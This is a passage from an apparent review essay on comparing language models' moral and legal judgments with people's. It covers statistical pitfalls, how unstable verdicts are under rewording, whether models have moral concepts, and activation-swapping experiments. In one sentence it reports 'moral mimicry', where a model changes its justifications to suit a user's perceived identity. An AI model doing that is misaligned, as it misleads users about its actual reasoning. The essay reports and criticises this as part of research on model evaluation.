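Models took a rule's purpose into account in the everyday stories, much as people did, but GPT-4o ignored sympathy in the war crimes appeal. A model could consistently attend to purpose and disregard sympathy in both settings, because they are different kinds of consideration. Judges openly cite a law's purpose when they interpret it, and purposivists think they should, but no respectable theory of interpretation supports favouring a defendant because of his life story.

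Posner's explanation is that training teaches models the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, but gives them no access to the motives behind it. A judge who felt sorry for a defendant will usually give a legal reason for the decision, so a model trained on the opinion learns the legal reason. By contrast, people arguing about a guide dog in a restaurant have no need to hide their motives. This would also explain why models resemble law students, who learn from the same opinions and have not yet had to decide real cases.

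The instructions probably matter at least as much. Katz and Zamir could move the same models from strict formalism to ignoring the law by changing the instructions. A file of briefs and precedents encourages a legal answer, but the model can answer a question about shoes in a flat as a guest or host might.

Two experiments could distinguish between these explanations. Students in Flanagan and colleagues' study were more willing to call a dog owner a rule-breaker when the owner was cruel. The cruel owner is an everyday parallel to the unsympathetic defendant, so the first experiment would give models the same case. If they ignored the cruelty too, their indifference to sympathy would not be limited to courtrooms. If they judged the cruel owner as the students did, a second experiment could present the same facts as an appeal, with briefs and a precedent, to test whether the cruelty stopped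 affecting their judgments.

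## What these comparisons can and cannot measure

Like the earlier experiments, one with the cruel dog owner would reduce each model's answers to averages, effect sizes and correlations. These figures can be misleading even when the stories are well designed. Most of the problems can be fixed, though some fixes work much better than others.

### Equal gaps, unequal effect sizes

Cohen's d makes a model's effects look larger when its answers vary little. Suppose people and a model both rate a careless driver's blame at 4.0 on a seven-point scale when nobody gets hurt and at 4.8 when a child dies. If the standard deviation is 1.6 for people and 0.3 for the model, d is 0.5 for people and about 2.7 for the model, even though the death raises both ratings by 0.8 points.

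People tend to think that an expensive scarf is a more generous present than a cheap coat. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, the effect size was d = 9.25 in GPT-3.5, compared with 0.78 in a large human sample.

Researchers can easily fix this by reporting the difference in points on the scale, along with each standard deviation. They can also divide both differences by the human standard deviation, which gives 0.5 for both people and the model in the invented example. Neither method helps much near the end of a scale, because a model that already rates the lucky driver 6.8 out of 7 can rate the unlucky one at most 0.2 points higher.

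Another problem is that correlations ignore the size of differences, as the flood story showed. Suppose people also judge a careful driver and give him 2.0 whether or not a child dies.

| Invented ratings of blame | Careful, nobody hurt | Careful, child dies | Careless, nobody hurt | Careless, child dies | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 | |
| A model that doubles every difference | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 1.00 |
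| A model that also blames the careful driver for bad luck | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.96 |

Each of the first model's ratings is 3 less than twice the human rating. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is exactly 1, because the points lie on a rising straight line and correlation doesn't depend on how steep that line is. Yet the model adds 1.6 points of blame for the child's death, while people add 0.8.

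The other model's ratings follow a different pattern from people's. People judge only the careless driver more harshly when the child dies, while this model judges both drivers more harshly, by the same amount. In the human ratings, the death adds 0.8 points for the careless driver and nothing for the careful one. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another. The interaction is 0.8 in the human ratings and zero in the model's. A correlation of 0.96 does not reveal this difference, much as GPT-4's correlation with people on the causal stories did not reveal its failure to reverse its judgment of Billy.

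A comparison should report raw differences, standard deviations and interactions, and use the correlation only as a rough summary. Estimates of interactions are less precise than estimates of simple differences, so they require more answers, which are cheap to collect from a model but expensive to collect from people.

### A hundred runs are not a hundred people

Researchers who question a hundred randomly chosen people learn about the population those people came from, but running GPT-4 a hundred times shows only how it answers one prompt at one temperature, because every run samples from the same probabilities. If the developer reveals these probabilities, researchers don't need to estimate them from repeated runs. *Prompting from the bench*, for example, used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly.

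A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference. A low p-value in a study of people is evidence that the difference exists in the population, whereas a low p-value across runs of one model is evidence only that the model's probabilities differ between two prompts. Those probabilities nearly always differ a little, because the prompts contain different words.

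With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose a model's average blame ratings for two drivers differ by 0.05 points, which is too little to matter, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3. The p-value is about 0.24 with 100 runs per driver and about 0.0002 with 1,000. A researcher who keeps adding runs until p falls below 0.05 can also get a significant result by luck when there is no difference.

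Researchers can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance and stating the smallest difference that would interest them, as Jhang did with five percentage points in the study of hindsight. But however many runs they do, they can only learn whether a result holds for other stories or other models by testing more of them.

### When every run gives the same answer

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu discovered the correct-answer effect by accident. For *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought*, they took 14 experiments from Many Labs 2, a project that had repeated well-known psychology studies with thousands of people, and ran each about 1,000 times on GPT-3.5. In each of six experiments, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer to a central question in at least 99% of runs, which left too little variation for the planned analysis. Of the eight experiments they could analyse, GPT-3.5 reproduced the original result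 in three, while the human replications had reproduced it in four.

One of the six asked whether it is permissible to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five people. In Many Labs 2, 17% of people said that it was. All 1,030 runs of GPT-3.5 said that it was not. The researchers then told the model to answer as a person with a random age, race, religion, sex and education, which is an obvious way to imitate a varied population, but all 982 of those runs gave the same answer.

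The researchers also reversed the order of the options. Six of the nine answers they checked still appeared in at least 90% of runs. One of the other three was GPT-3.5's description of its own politics, which changed from strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs to strongly liberal in 99.3%, because the model nearly always picked the last option. Near-unanimous answers can therefore result from the order of the options.

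The order also affects what we can conclude from Knobe's chairman case. With the original order, GPT-3.5 praised the helpful chairman as readily as it blamed the harmful one. With the order reversed, it gave the helpful chairman no praise in 96% of runs and still gave the harmful one the highest degree of blame in 94%. The first result suggests that the model has no asymmetry between praise and blame, while the second suggests a larger asymmetry than people have.

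Later models' answers have also varied less than people's. Schröder and colleagues collected ratings of 30 moral scenarios on a scale from −4 to 4. The standard deviation of people's ratings was above 1 for every scenario, while GPT-4o-mini's was below 0.3 for all but one. Raising the temperature only partly helps. In Nunes and colleagues' study, the models still varied less than people at the best settings the researchers could find.

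### The same conflict, told differently

A model that gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question may still change its answer when the story or the question changes slightly. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measures this with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. One model rewrote the posts without changing the conflict. Four others (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5) then judged whether the narrator, the other person, both or neither was at fault.

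| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail or sentence, such as a mention of the weather | 7.5% |
| A hint about who was to blame, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| The point of view from which the story is told | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to the system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions or fixed options at all | 55.0% |

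In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, although caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody when he ended with a question, but three of the four blamed him when he ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead.

Trivial edits probably have a small effect on the models' verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the rate of changed verdicts as no higher than the models' own inconsistency, since three identical runs failed to agree on 8.3% of the stories. The right figure for comparison is lower, because three runs have more chances to disagree than a single new run has to differ from the majority of three. For GPT-4.1, trivial edits changed 7.3% of verdicts, while identical runs disagreed on only 3.9% of stories.

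The larger figures also need careful interpretation. The versions with a new point of view dropped the forum's slang, and being "at fault" may not mean quite the same as being an "asshole", the forum's term. When the models could answer freely, another model had to sort their advice into verdicts, and two people who tried the same task agreed on only 66% of the answers. More importantly, nobody gave the rewritten posts to people, who might also blame the original narrator more or less when somebody else tells the story.

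Longer reasoning did little to make verdicts more stable. Four reasoning models changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the task format changed, close to the figures for ordinary models.

### Identical legal questions, different winners

Models' answers to legal questions can also be unstable. According to *Prompting from the bench*, Choi (2025) generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five scenarios about legal interpretation and found that the models' answers depended considerably on the phrasing. *Prompting from the bench* put 138 insurance disputes to models in nine forms, some of which differed only in whether they asked "yes or no?" or "no or yes?". The paper warns that a party to a lawsuit could look for the wording that gives the answer it wants.

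Some models change their answer even when the wording stays the same. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, summarised 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They asked each of three models 20 times who should win each case, with the temperature at zero, which should make the answers as repeatable as possible. Claude 3.5 named different winners in different runs for 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o for 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 for 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in them; they differed in how much weight they gave each argument.

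These percentages make the models look more erratic than they usually were, because a case counted as unstable if even one answer out of 20 differed from the rest. Many of the unstable cases for GPT-4o and Gemini had only one such answer. The cases were also hard by design, and a model that always gave the same answer to a question that divided three judges would be showing the correct-answer effect.

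This wavering is probably a poor guide to which cases divide people, because the three models' answers mostly wavered on different cases. Answer stability correlated only weakly between models (0.12 to 0.18), so much of the variation seems to come from the particular model.

Any two of the three models picked the same winner in 70% to 79% of answers, while each agreed with the court in only 46% to 54%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have favoured one side, or that similar training makes the models answer alike. If training is the reason, a second and third model add less independent evidence to a study than they seem to.

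### Changes that ought to matter

A model should also change its answer when the meaning changes. Schröder and colleagues tested this with the rewordings that turned shaming an elder into shaving him. They had 374 people rate either the original or the reworded scenarios. The people's average rating moved by 2.20 points per scenario, while GPT-4o-mini's moved by only 0.42. Ratings from one of Meta's Llama models moved by 1.18. Centaur, which is that Llama model trained further on about ten million human answers from psychology experiments, moved by 1.25, so the extra training made almost no difference.

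Some of the reworded scenarios, such as the one about the elderly mosquito, are odd, and a person might wonder whether the wording was intentional, although both people and models received a warning that strange wording was not an error. Other scenarios are ordinary. People approved of a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved of one to free *rightfully* convicted prisoners (−1.35), while GPT-4o-mini rated them 3.86 and 3.81.

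In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which somebody could break a moral rule for a good reason. They then changed the dilemmas in ways that moral psychologists already knew to affect people, by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with family. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

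In a survey, 132 people judged 20 of the dilemmas and showed similar shifts, but the order by size was different. Making the victims family members had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by vivid suffering (10.5) and the stated benefits (8.3). Most models responded most strongly to the stated benefits.

Models that agreed more often with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond more like people when the dilemmas were changed. GPT-4o-mini matched the human verdict on 65% of the originals, and OpenHermes, a small open model, on only 35%. Yet OpenHermes's shifts in judgment correlated better with people's when the change concerned benefits (0.52 compared with 0.40) or suffering (0.61 compared with 0.50). Twenty dilemmas are too few to rank the two models with confidence, but the result shows why agreement on one version of a story is a poor guide to agreement on another.

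A model can therefore fail by changing its verdict when only a story's wording has changed, or by keeping its verdict when the meaning has changed. A test of stability alone would give a high score to a model whose verdicts did not depend on the stories' content. It is better to include both kinds of rewording in the same experiment.

### Why average effects can still be stable

An average effect can be stable even when individual verdicts are not. If rewording a story turns as many verdicts towards blame as away from it, the average does not change, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva found roughly this balance for trivial edits. Even a rewording that pushes all the verdicts one way may leave the effect unchanged. For example, if telling the bath story in the third person adds half a point of blame for both Anna and Beth, the gap between them, which measures the effect of luck, stays the same.

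This helps explain why Nunes and colleagues still found that a rule's text and purpose both mattered after they changed the instructions and reversed the scale. But new wording can still change the gap between two endings if it affects one more than the other. Experimenters can check for this by using several wordings with each ending and comparing the gaps. Sauter and Schirmer did part of this, asking every question in three forms and two orders, ten times each, and averaging the 60 answers. Averaging makes conclusions about a model's average answer more reliable, but it doesn't help someone who asks the model once and acts on the answer.

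### Missing answers and missing reasoning

The 2023 models often failed to return a usable number, and researchers had to discard those runs. Losing runs at random only makes the results less precise. But a model may be more likely to refuse when a story is distressing. Suppose it answers in all 100 runs where the boy in the bath is fine, but in only 40 of the 100 where he drowns. If the 60 missing answers would have been lenient, the remaining 40 exaggerate the effect of the drowning.

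Researchers could reveal the problem by reporting the number of usable answers for each version. They can then work out how the result would change if every missing answer had been as lenient or as harsh as possible. With 60 answers missing, the range of possible results would be too wide to be very useful. Newer models follow formats better, so fewer answers go missing, but a strict format can force a model to give a judgment it would not otherwise have given. With no instructions or options, the models in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study gave no verdict on 21% of the original posts and blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of answers, compared with 38.2% when they had to choose.

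Many of the experiments also told the model to answer without explaining its reasoning, and it is unclear how much this matters. Having to explain first changed 22.8% of the verdicts on the Reddit posts, though some of those would have changed if the model had just been asked again. Sauter and Schirmer switched reasoning off in their main experiment, and switching it on changed the results only marginally. Researchers can settle the question for a given experiment by running both versions, which is worth doing because many people now use models that reason before they answer.

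### The people, the models and the stories

The human samples also limit these comparisons. Most came from the United States, with others from Ireland and Brazil, and some were very small, such as the 22 people who rated Bill and his deadly gadget. A model that differs from these samples may be closer to people elsewhere. The obvious remedy is to use larger samples from more countries. An easier step is to split the human sample in half at random and correlate the halves. If they correlate at only 0.8, researchers should not expect a model's correlation with the human ratings to reach 0.95.

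Developers often withdraw models within a year or two, so other researchers cannot repeat many of these experiments. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme say they cannot guarantee reproducible results because companies change their systems out of public view. Anyone who keeps a copy of an open-weight model, whose internal numbers are public, can repeat experiments on it indefinitely, but the most widely used models are mostly not open-weight.

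New stories guard against memorised answers only until they go online, usually when the researchers publish them. Changing the names, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme did for the parties in the appeals they used, protects less well because a model could still recognise a case from its facts.

### Replacing human participants

These limits matter most to researchers who want to use models instead of people. Dillion and colleagues (2023), as described by Schröder and colleagues, compared GPT-3.5's judgments of 464 moral scenarios from earlier studies with people's and found a correlation of 0.95. Dillion and colleagues took this as a sign that models could replace participants in some tasks, such as trying out scenarios, but acknowledged that models average over individual differences and are insensitive to culture.

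The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because a model can get a high one just by telling good acts from bad ones. Schröder and colleagues used 30 of the same scenarios and found correlations of 0.97 or more for all four of their models. But on the scale from −4 to 4, none of people's average ratings for those 30 fell between −1.9 and 2.3, so every act was clearly good or clearly bad. A rater who answered only "ethical" or "unethical" and sorted the scenarios correctly would have correlated with people at 0.99. The full set of 464 presumably contains more doubtful cases, so this doesn't fully account for the original finding. On the reworded scenarios, where people's averages were mostly closer to the middle, GPT-4o-mini's correlation fell to 0.53 and Centaur's to 0.61.

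Molly Crockett and Lisa Messeri object to replacing human participants with models on broader grounds. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), they warn that scientists who rely on such tools may believe they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those the tools can test. A psychologist who can easily simulate participants would have a reason to study questions that can be written as vignettes and neglect others.

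Schröder and colleagues also raise a practical objection, which they attribute to Harding and colleagues. However often a model has matched people before, a researcher can't know that it will match them in a new experiment without asking people, and after that the model's answers are no longer needed. Supporters could reply that checking a sample of the stories might justify trusting the model on the rest. This is reasonable if the rest are similar in the ways that matter, but stories with nearly identical wording can differ in meaning, as when "shame" is changed to "shave".

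Centaur's developers claim that it can simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Schröder and colleagues reject that claim, and the question remains open. Harrington and Stillwell's *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* tested whether GPT-4, Claude and Gemini could reproduce jurors' reasoning and concluded that for now they cannot. None of this evidence comes from the newest models, which may do better.

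Both sides accept that models can be useful for pilot tests, in which researchers try out their materials before recruiting people, but even these tests can mislead. One experiment in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought* concerned how likely a student was to be called on in class. People rated this as slightly more likely if the student had not prepared (d = 0.18), as though that were tempting fate. GPT-3.5 rated it as much less likely (d = −2.49). A researcher who had piloted the study on GPT-3.5 would have expected a very large effect in the wrong direction.

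## Whether the models have the concepts

A psychologist who wants to use a model in place of participants needs it to predict their answers, so it hardly matters to her whether the model has the concept of negligence or has only learned how people use the word. The difference matters to someone who wants a judgment on a case that people haven't been asked about. A model that has the concept should handle the new case, but one that has learned only the usual signs of negligence may go wrong when those signs are missing or misleading.

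Philosophers disagreed about what it takes to have a concept long before language models existed. Suppose an anthropologist spends years with a community that has strict taboos. She can tell which acts its members will call taboo, even acts she has never seen, and she can explain why. But nothing is taboo to her, and she feels no horror when somebody breaks a taboo. She can apply the concept and reason with it, but philosophers would disagree about whether she fully has it. They disagree about models for similar reasons.

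### Concepts as patterns of use

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that, in a large class of cases, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. On Robert Brandom's later, inferential account, somebody who has a concept knows what would justify applying it, what follows from applying it and what it rules out. A parrot that squawks "red" whenever it sees something red sorts things correctly but lacks the concept, because it draws no conclusions from the word, such as that the thing is coloured or that it isn't green.

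Someone who has the concept of negligence infers from "Ms Russel was negligent" that she should have noticed the risk of a flood, but not that she did. They take the judgment back if they learn that nobody could have noticed the risk. On this view, vignettes can show whether a model has the concept if they cover enough connected judgments. A single verdict shows little, because the parrot could give the same one.

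Three of the four models from 2023 rated Ms Russel as more aware of the danger when the flood came, although she believed in both endings that there would be no flood. That looks like a misuse of the concept of awareness. But people rated her as more negligent when the flood came, although she had the same evidence in both endings, and nobody concludes that people lack the concept of negligence. The view therefore has to allow for some errors, and it doesn't specify how many a model can make and still have the concept.

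In the kidney experiments, the models seemed willing to judge that a patient had caused a harm but resisted finding fault with him. Hosseini and colleagues relate their results to a theory of blame that Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe published in 2014, which separates these two judgments. A model that calls a patient responsible and concludes nothing from it may still have the whole concept, though someone who follows Brandom might say it has only half. A doctor can think that a smoker is responsible for his illness and still believe that it should not affect his treatment. Whether a responsible patient should go to the back of the queue is a moral question, so a model that answers "no" hasn't misunderstood the word "responsible".

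### Contact with the world and with other people

Others think that using a concept correctly is not enough to show that a model has it. John Searle argued in 1980 that a man in a closed room could answer written questions in Chinese perfectly by following a rulebook for manipulating the characters, without understanding any Chinese. *BACH-V* (2026), a study of how language models represent human values, starts from a related concern. People connect abstract concepts such as equality to experiences, expectations about what follows and ways of acting, but a model might produce the same sentences just by completing patterns of text.

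Contact with the world seems more important for the concept of mud than for the concept of a rule. People learn much of what they know about rules and negligence from what others say. But they have also spilled drinks, broken rules and been angry with careless friends, and some philosophers think that this experience is essential to having these concepts. P. F. Strawson argued in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) that holding people responsible is closely connected with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, which we have because we take part in relationships with them. One could conclude that somebody who has never resented an injury or felt guilty doesn't fully understand what blame is.

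*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating models like people, concludes that current models don't have moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

Someone who holds this view could accept that a model matched people's judgments on every vignette, old and new, and still deny that it had the concept of blame. Facts about the model's situation, such as whether it has anything to lose when people blame it, would bear more directly on the question. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, which resembles the way adults correct a child, but a child can also complain that a scolding was unfair and learns to scold others.

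The requirement of concern may be too strict. Some psychopaths can say which acts are wrong but do not care. Philosophers disagree about whether these psychopaths have the concept of a wrong act. If they do, then concern is not necessary for having the concept, and a model's lack of concern would not be evidence that the model lacks it.

### Staying neutral

Almeida and colleagues take no position on whether models have concepts. They use words such as "intuition" and "concept" for convenience, and if models turn out to have no mental states, they want these words to refer to "functionally similar but fundamentally different entities". They justify this approach on practical grounds. People's accounts of their own thinking are unreliable, so psychologists developed indirect methods of studying it. Models' accounts of their own workings are also unreliable, and the same methods may help there.

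They separate a system's hardware from the abstract logic by which it gets from a question to an answer. Computer chips and neurons differ, but the logic could still be roughly the same. Experiments can count against this similarity, particularly when psychologists designed them to tell rival explanations apart. In one story, Billy and another person are both present, and either alone would have set off a detector. People rate Billy as less of a cause when he breaks a rule, while GPT-4 rated him as more of one. GPT-4 was therefore not functionally similar to people on that story, whatever we think about its mental states.

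An experiment can sensibly stay neutral on whether the models have the concepts. But a model and a person can give similar answers on average and still react differently to a new detail, or react the same way for different reasons. Anyone who wants to rely on the similarity has to decide whether it must hold for average answers, for reactions to new details, or for reasons.

### Competence and imitation

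In 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published "A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models" in *Nature*. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, explained to UAB Reporter (2026) that the roadmap mainly distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises the roadmap's central worry, the "facsimile problem", as the possibility that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

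Imitation is hard to rule out because models were trained on the standard dilemmas and decades of commentary on the answers. May and his colleagues therefore want new questions, written so that a familiar-sounding answer will be wrong. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a very unusual set of family relationships, so there are presumably few ready answers to it online.

They also want each question asked in many versions, some with changes that matter morally and some with changes that don't. For example, lying to your wife is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning her surprise party, so a competent model should take the party into account. It should ignore whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday, because the day makes no moral difference.

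Nunes and colleagues used a similar standard when they argued that models have conceptual competence with rules. The roadmap's standard is stricter because answers must rest on the right reasons. An experimenter who sees only the answers can't observe those reasons and can only rule out shortcuts one at a time. For example, if a model changes its verdict on the lie when the party is mentioned, it isn't simply condemning every story that contains the word "lied".

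Someone who thinks of concepts as patterns of use might doubt that imitating a concept still differs from having it once a model has passed every such test. An imitation that never failed, even in strange new cases, would have to respond to the same features that people respond to, and on this view that is competence. Someone who thinks having a concept requires participation would still call it a very good imitation, and further tests of the same kind would not change their mind.

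On either view, a perfect imitator of people would differ from a competent judge because it would copy people's mistakes, such as rating a flood as having been more likely once they know it happened. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) offers some evidence on whether models just give the answers they predict people would give. It compared what models called morally right, what they predicted people would do and what they chose themselves. Their predictions moved towards loyalty depending on the relationship between the people involved, but their judgments of what was right stayed with fairness, and their own choices followed those judgments.

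So these models were not simply copying the behaviour they expected from people, though they may have been copying something else, such as the way people talk about how one ought to behave. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also cites earlier evidence of "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its justifications to the user's perceived identity. A model with stable commitments of its own should not change its justifications to suit the user.

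### The reasons behind a verdict

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations of models' moral judgment focus mainly on whether models match human judgments on carefully prepared scenarios. The writer of such a scenario has already picked out what matters.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) proposed scoring five abilities instead: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, stating the moral reasons those features provide, combining these reasons into a judgment and recognizing when more information is needed. In the flood story, this might mean giving the model a year of Ms Russel's farm correspondence rather than a tidy paragraph. The model would have to find the letter about the earlier flood among the invoices, decide how much that flood matters, explain why and notice if nobody had recorded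 the forecast.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) focused on the first ability and reached an optimistic conclusion. Morally irrelevant changes to a case affected how many features the eight models listed, but not what the features meant. In the Reddit study, retelling the same quarrel from another point of view changed about a quarter of verdicts. The two results are compatible if a model finds the same considerations each time but weighs them differently. A legal expert described the conflicting answers to appeals in the same way.

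Models can also agree with people about a verdict but explain it differently. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the moral grounds that people and models gave. For everyday wrongs, these were fairly similar. Both cited the prohibition of injury and harm most often. It made up 41.3% of the principles people mentioned, compared with 34.7% for the most advanced models and 37.7% for open models. People and models differed much more on questions of duty, where people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%) and models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0% for the most advanced models and 55.8% for open ones). Models also mentioned the duty to keep a promise far less often than people did, and harm, respect and justice more often.

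Suppose a man promises to return his neighbour's ladder, then says he needn't because it is raining in another city. Somebody who calls the excuse "irrelevant" has seen what is wrong with it. The answer "morally wrong" is a fair judgment of the man, but it doesn't identify the flaw in his excuse and would apply equally if he had stolen the ladder. On Brandom's account, the reasons for applying a concept are part of having it, so a model that chooses "morally wrong" has a real gap in its grasp of the concept. The choice is weaker evidence about how the model reached its verdict, because the reason it selects may not be what produced that verdict.

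### Abstract values and concrete judgments

If a person's moral concepts are consistent, what he says he values should help predict how he judges particular acts. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), an earlier study led by Nunes, tested this with two instruments from moral foundations theory, which explains moral judgment by a small set of basic concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, people rate how relevant each concern is to deciding whether something is wrong. In the Moral Foundations Vignettes, they judge short descriptions of particular violations. Someone who rates loyalty as highly relevant should judge an employee who publicly disparages her own company more harshly than other people do.

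The study used GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, after Gemini Pro and Llama 2 failed to give valid results. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* summarises the result by describing the models as hypocrites, in the sense that their abstract principles and concrete judgments didn't fully match.

But instruments built for people may be a poor fit for models. Researchers can check whether people who rate loyalty highly also judge disloyal acts more harshly, because people differ in how much they value loyalty and these differences last from one questionnaire to the next. If a model gives loyalty a 4 in every run, that rating can't predict differences in its verdicts, even if it governs all of them. The little variation that does occur between runs is mostly sampling noise, and there is no reason to expect noise in one set of answers to match noise in another.

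A better experiment would change the model's values and see whether its judgments follow. *BACH-V* describes a test of this sort and two easier ones. The easiest is whether a model's internal activity distinguishes one abstract value from another. The next is whether the model connects a value with events that are examples of it. The hardest is whether a value guides the model's choice between concrete options. According to the work reviewed in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, researchers can already detect from a model's activations which moral foundation is involved. A model could pass the first test and still fail the others, because information can be present in a model without affecting its decisions.

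### Swapping activations

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also change them and see which changes affect its judgments. Raimondi and colleagues did this with the Knobe effect, the tendency to call bad side effects more intentional than good ones. They had found the effect almost only in fine-tuned models.

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. In the pretrained versions, the activations in every layer were almost the same for stories with bad and good side effects, whereas in the fine-tuned versions they differed clearly, mostly in the middle and later layers. The researchers then ran each story through both versions of a model, replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the pretrained model's, and let the remaining fine-tuned layers process the result. They repeated this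 for every layer.

| Model | Gap between bad and good side effects | Smallest gap after swapping at one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 3.83 | 0.03 |

Raimondi and colleagues show that swapping activations at one critical layer is enough to remove the bias, but this doesn't establish their conclusion that the bias is confined to a small set of layers. Each layer's activations contain the results of all the earlier layers, so a swap at layer 15 discards everything that fine-tuning changed in the first 15. The experiment shows that the later layers alone don't produce the bias, but the changes that produce it could still be spread over many of the earlier layers.

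The swap may also have removed more than the Knobe effect. The researchers gave the altered models four standard tests, and the average score fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points. Mistral's individual scores changed more. Its score on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 56% to 46%, while two other scores rose by three and six points. All three changes brought it closer to the pretrained version, which suggests that the swap undid a good deal of the fine-tuning. None of the four tests measures whether the altered model can still tell a deliberate killing from an accident. The gap would also disappear if the model gave every story the same middling number.

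A component that changes a model's moral answers might respond to moral content, to norms of every kind (including etiquette and prudence) or just to certain words. To separate these possibilities, *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) compared moral prompts with prompts about other norms in 14 open models. Annotators rated the moral content of the first set at 2.8 out of 3 on average, and that of the second at 0.2. The Knobe stories had no such controls. Bill's gadget "would kill babies", and the activations may have differed between good and bad stories partly because of words like "kill".

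It is also unclear whether removing the effect improves the model's grasp of intention. Raimondi and colleagues call the effect a bias, but if Knobe is right that moral considerations are part of the ordinary concept of intention, the altered models have lost part of that concept. We can't determine which view is right by locating the effect in a network, just as we couldn't by locating it in a person's brain.

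The role of fine-tuning doesn't show that the models are only imitating, either. According to Raimondi and colleagues, fine-tuning amplified an asymmetry that the models had already picked up from human writing. People also acquire their concepts partly through correction. It would suggest imitation if a model had learned to disapprove of a baby's death in this one format but made no use of intention anywhere else. Nobody has tested these models for that.

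### Would people pass?

People's judgments also depend on things that should make no difference. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that in a study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), the wording of moral questions affected people's answers somewhat and models' answers far more. The researchers examined omission bias, a preference for letting harm happen over causing it, and a yes–no bias, in which the answer depends on which option "yes" stands for and which "no" stands for. The models also favoured altruistic choices more than people did. The researchers caution that this may come from fine-tuning for helpfulness and harmlessness and need not reflect deep moral reasoning.

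Some shifts in people's judgments are not obviously failures. People are more willing to sacrifice one person for five by diverting a trolley than by pushing a man in front of it. *A moral Turing test* describes this as a framing effect and reports that two old versions of GPT-3.5 showed it too. But if harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect, as many philosophers think, people are responding to a relevant difference. Sauter and Schirmer found that people are more willing to break a moral rule for relatives, which many would also defend. The effect of describing the victims' suffering vividly is harder to defend if the suffering was just as bad in the plain version.

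People would therefore fail some of the tests by the roadmap's standard. We still credit them with the concepts because we can usually tell a slip from a misunderstanding. A tired native speaker makes grammatical mistakes but corrects them when he hears them. Similarly, most people who read about both mothers in the bath story, or both farm owners, blamed the two women equally, so they seem to know that the ending should not affect blame even when it influences them. Among the 2023 models, however, the ending affected Claude 2.1's and Llama 2's blame ratings more when they saw both stories than when they saw only one.

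Experimenters could test this more directly by pointing out an inconsistency and asking for a second answer. They would have to challenge good answers as well as bad ones, because otherwise a model that changes its answer after every objection would appear to correct all its mistakes. A person who has the concept of negligence should accept that Ms Russel knew no more in one ending than in the other, and should reject the claim that she was negligent because her kitchens were new.

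*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes to avoid the comparison with people by defining competence through structural conditions that a set of judgments has to meet. A model could then count as competent even if people didn't meet the conditions. The conditions would still need a defence, since a model that blamed every unlucky driver for the same reason would be consistent.

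## When a divergence from human judgment is a fault

A model could have the concept of blame, apply it consistently and still be wrong to blame the unlucky driver more. Whether it is wrong depends on what its judgments ought to match. That standard might be what people actually judge, what they would judge without bias, or the correct moral or legal view, whether or not most people hold it.

These standards can conflict. Suppose a model blames Anna and Beth equally, though Anna's son drowned in the bath and Beth's was fine. The model disagrees with people who read about only one of the mothers but agrees with most of those who read about both. Philosophers disagree about whether the mothers deserve equal blame.

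### What people actually judge

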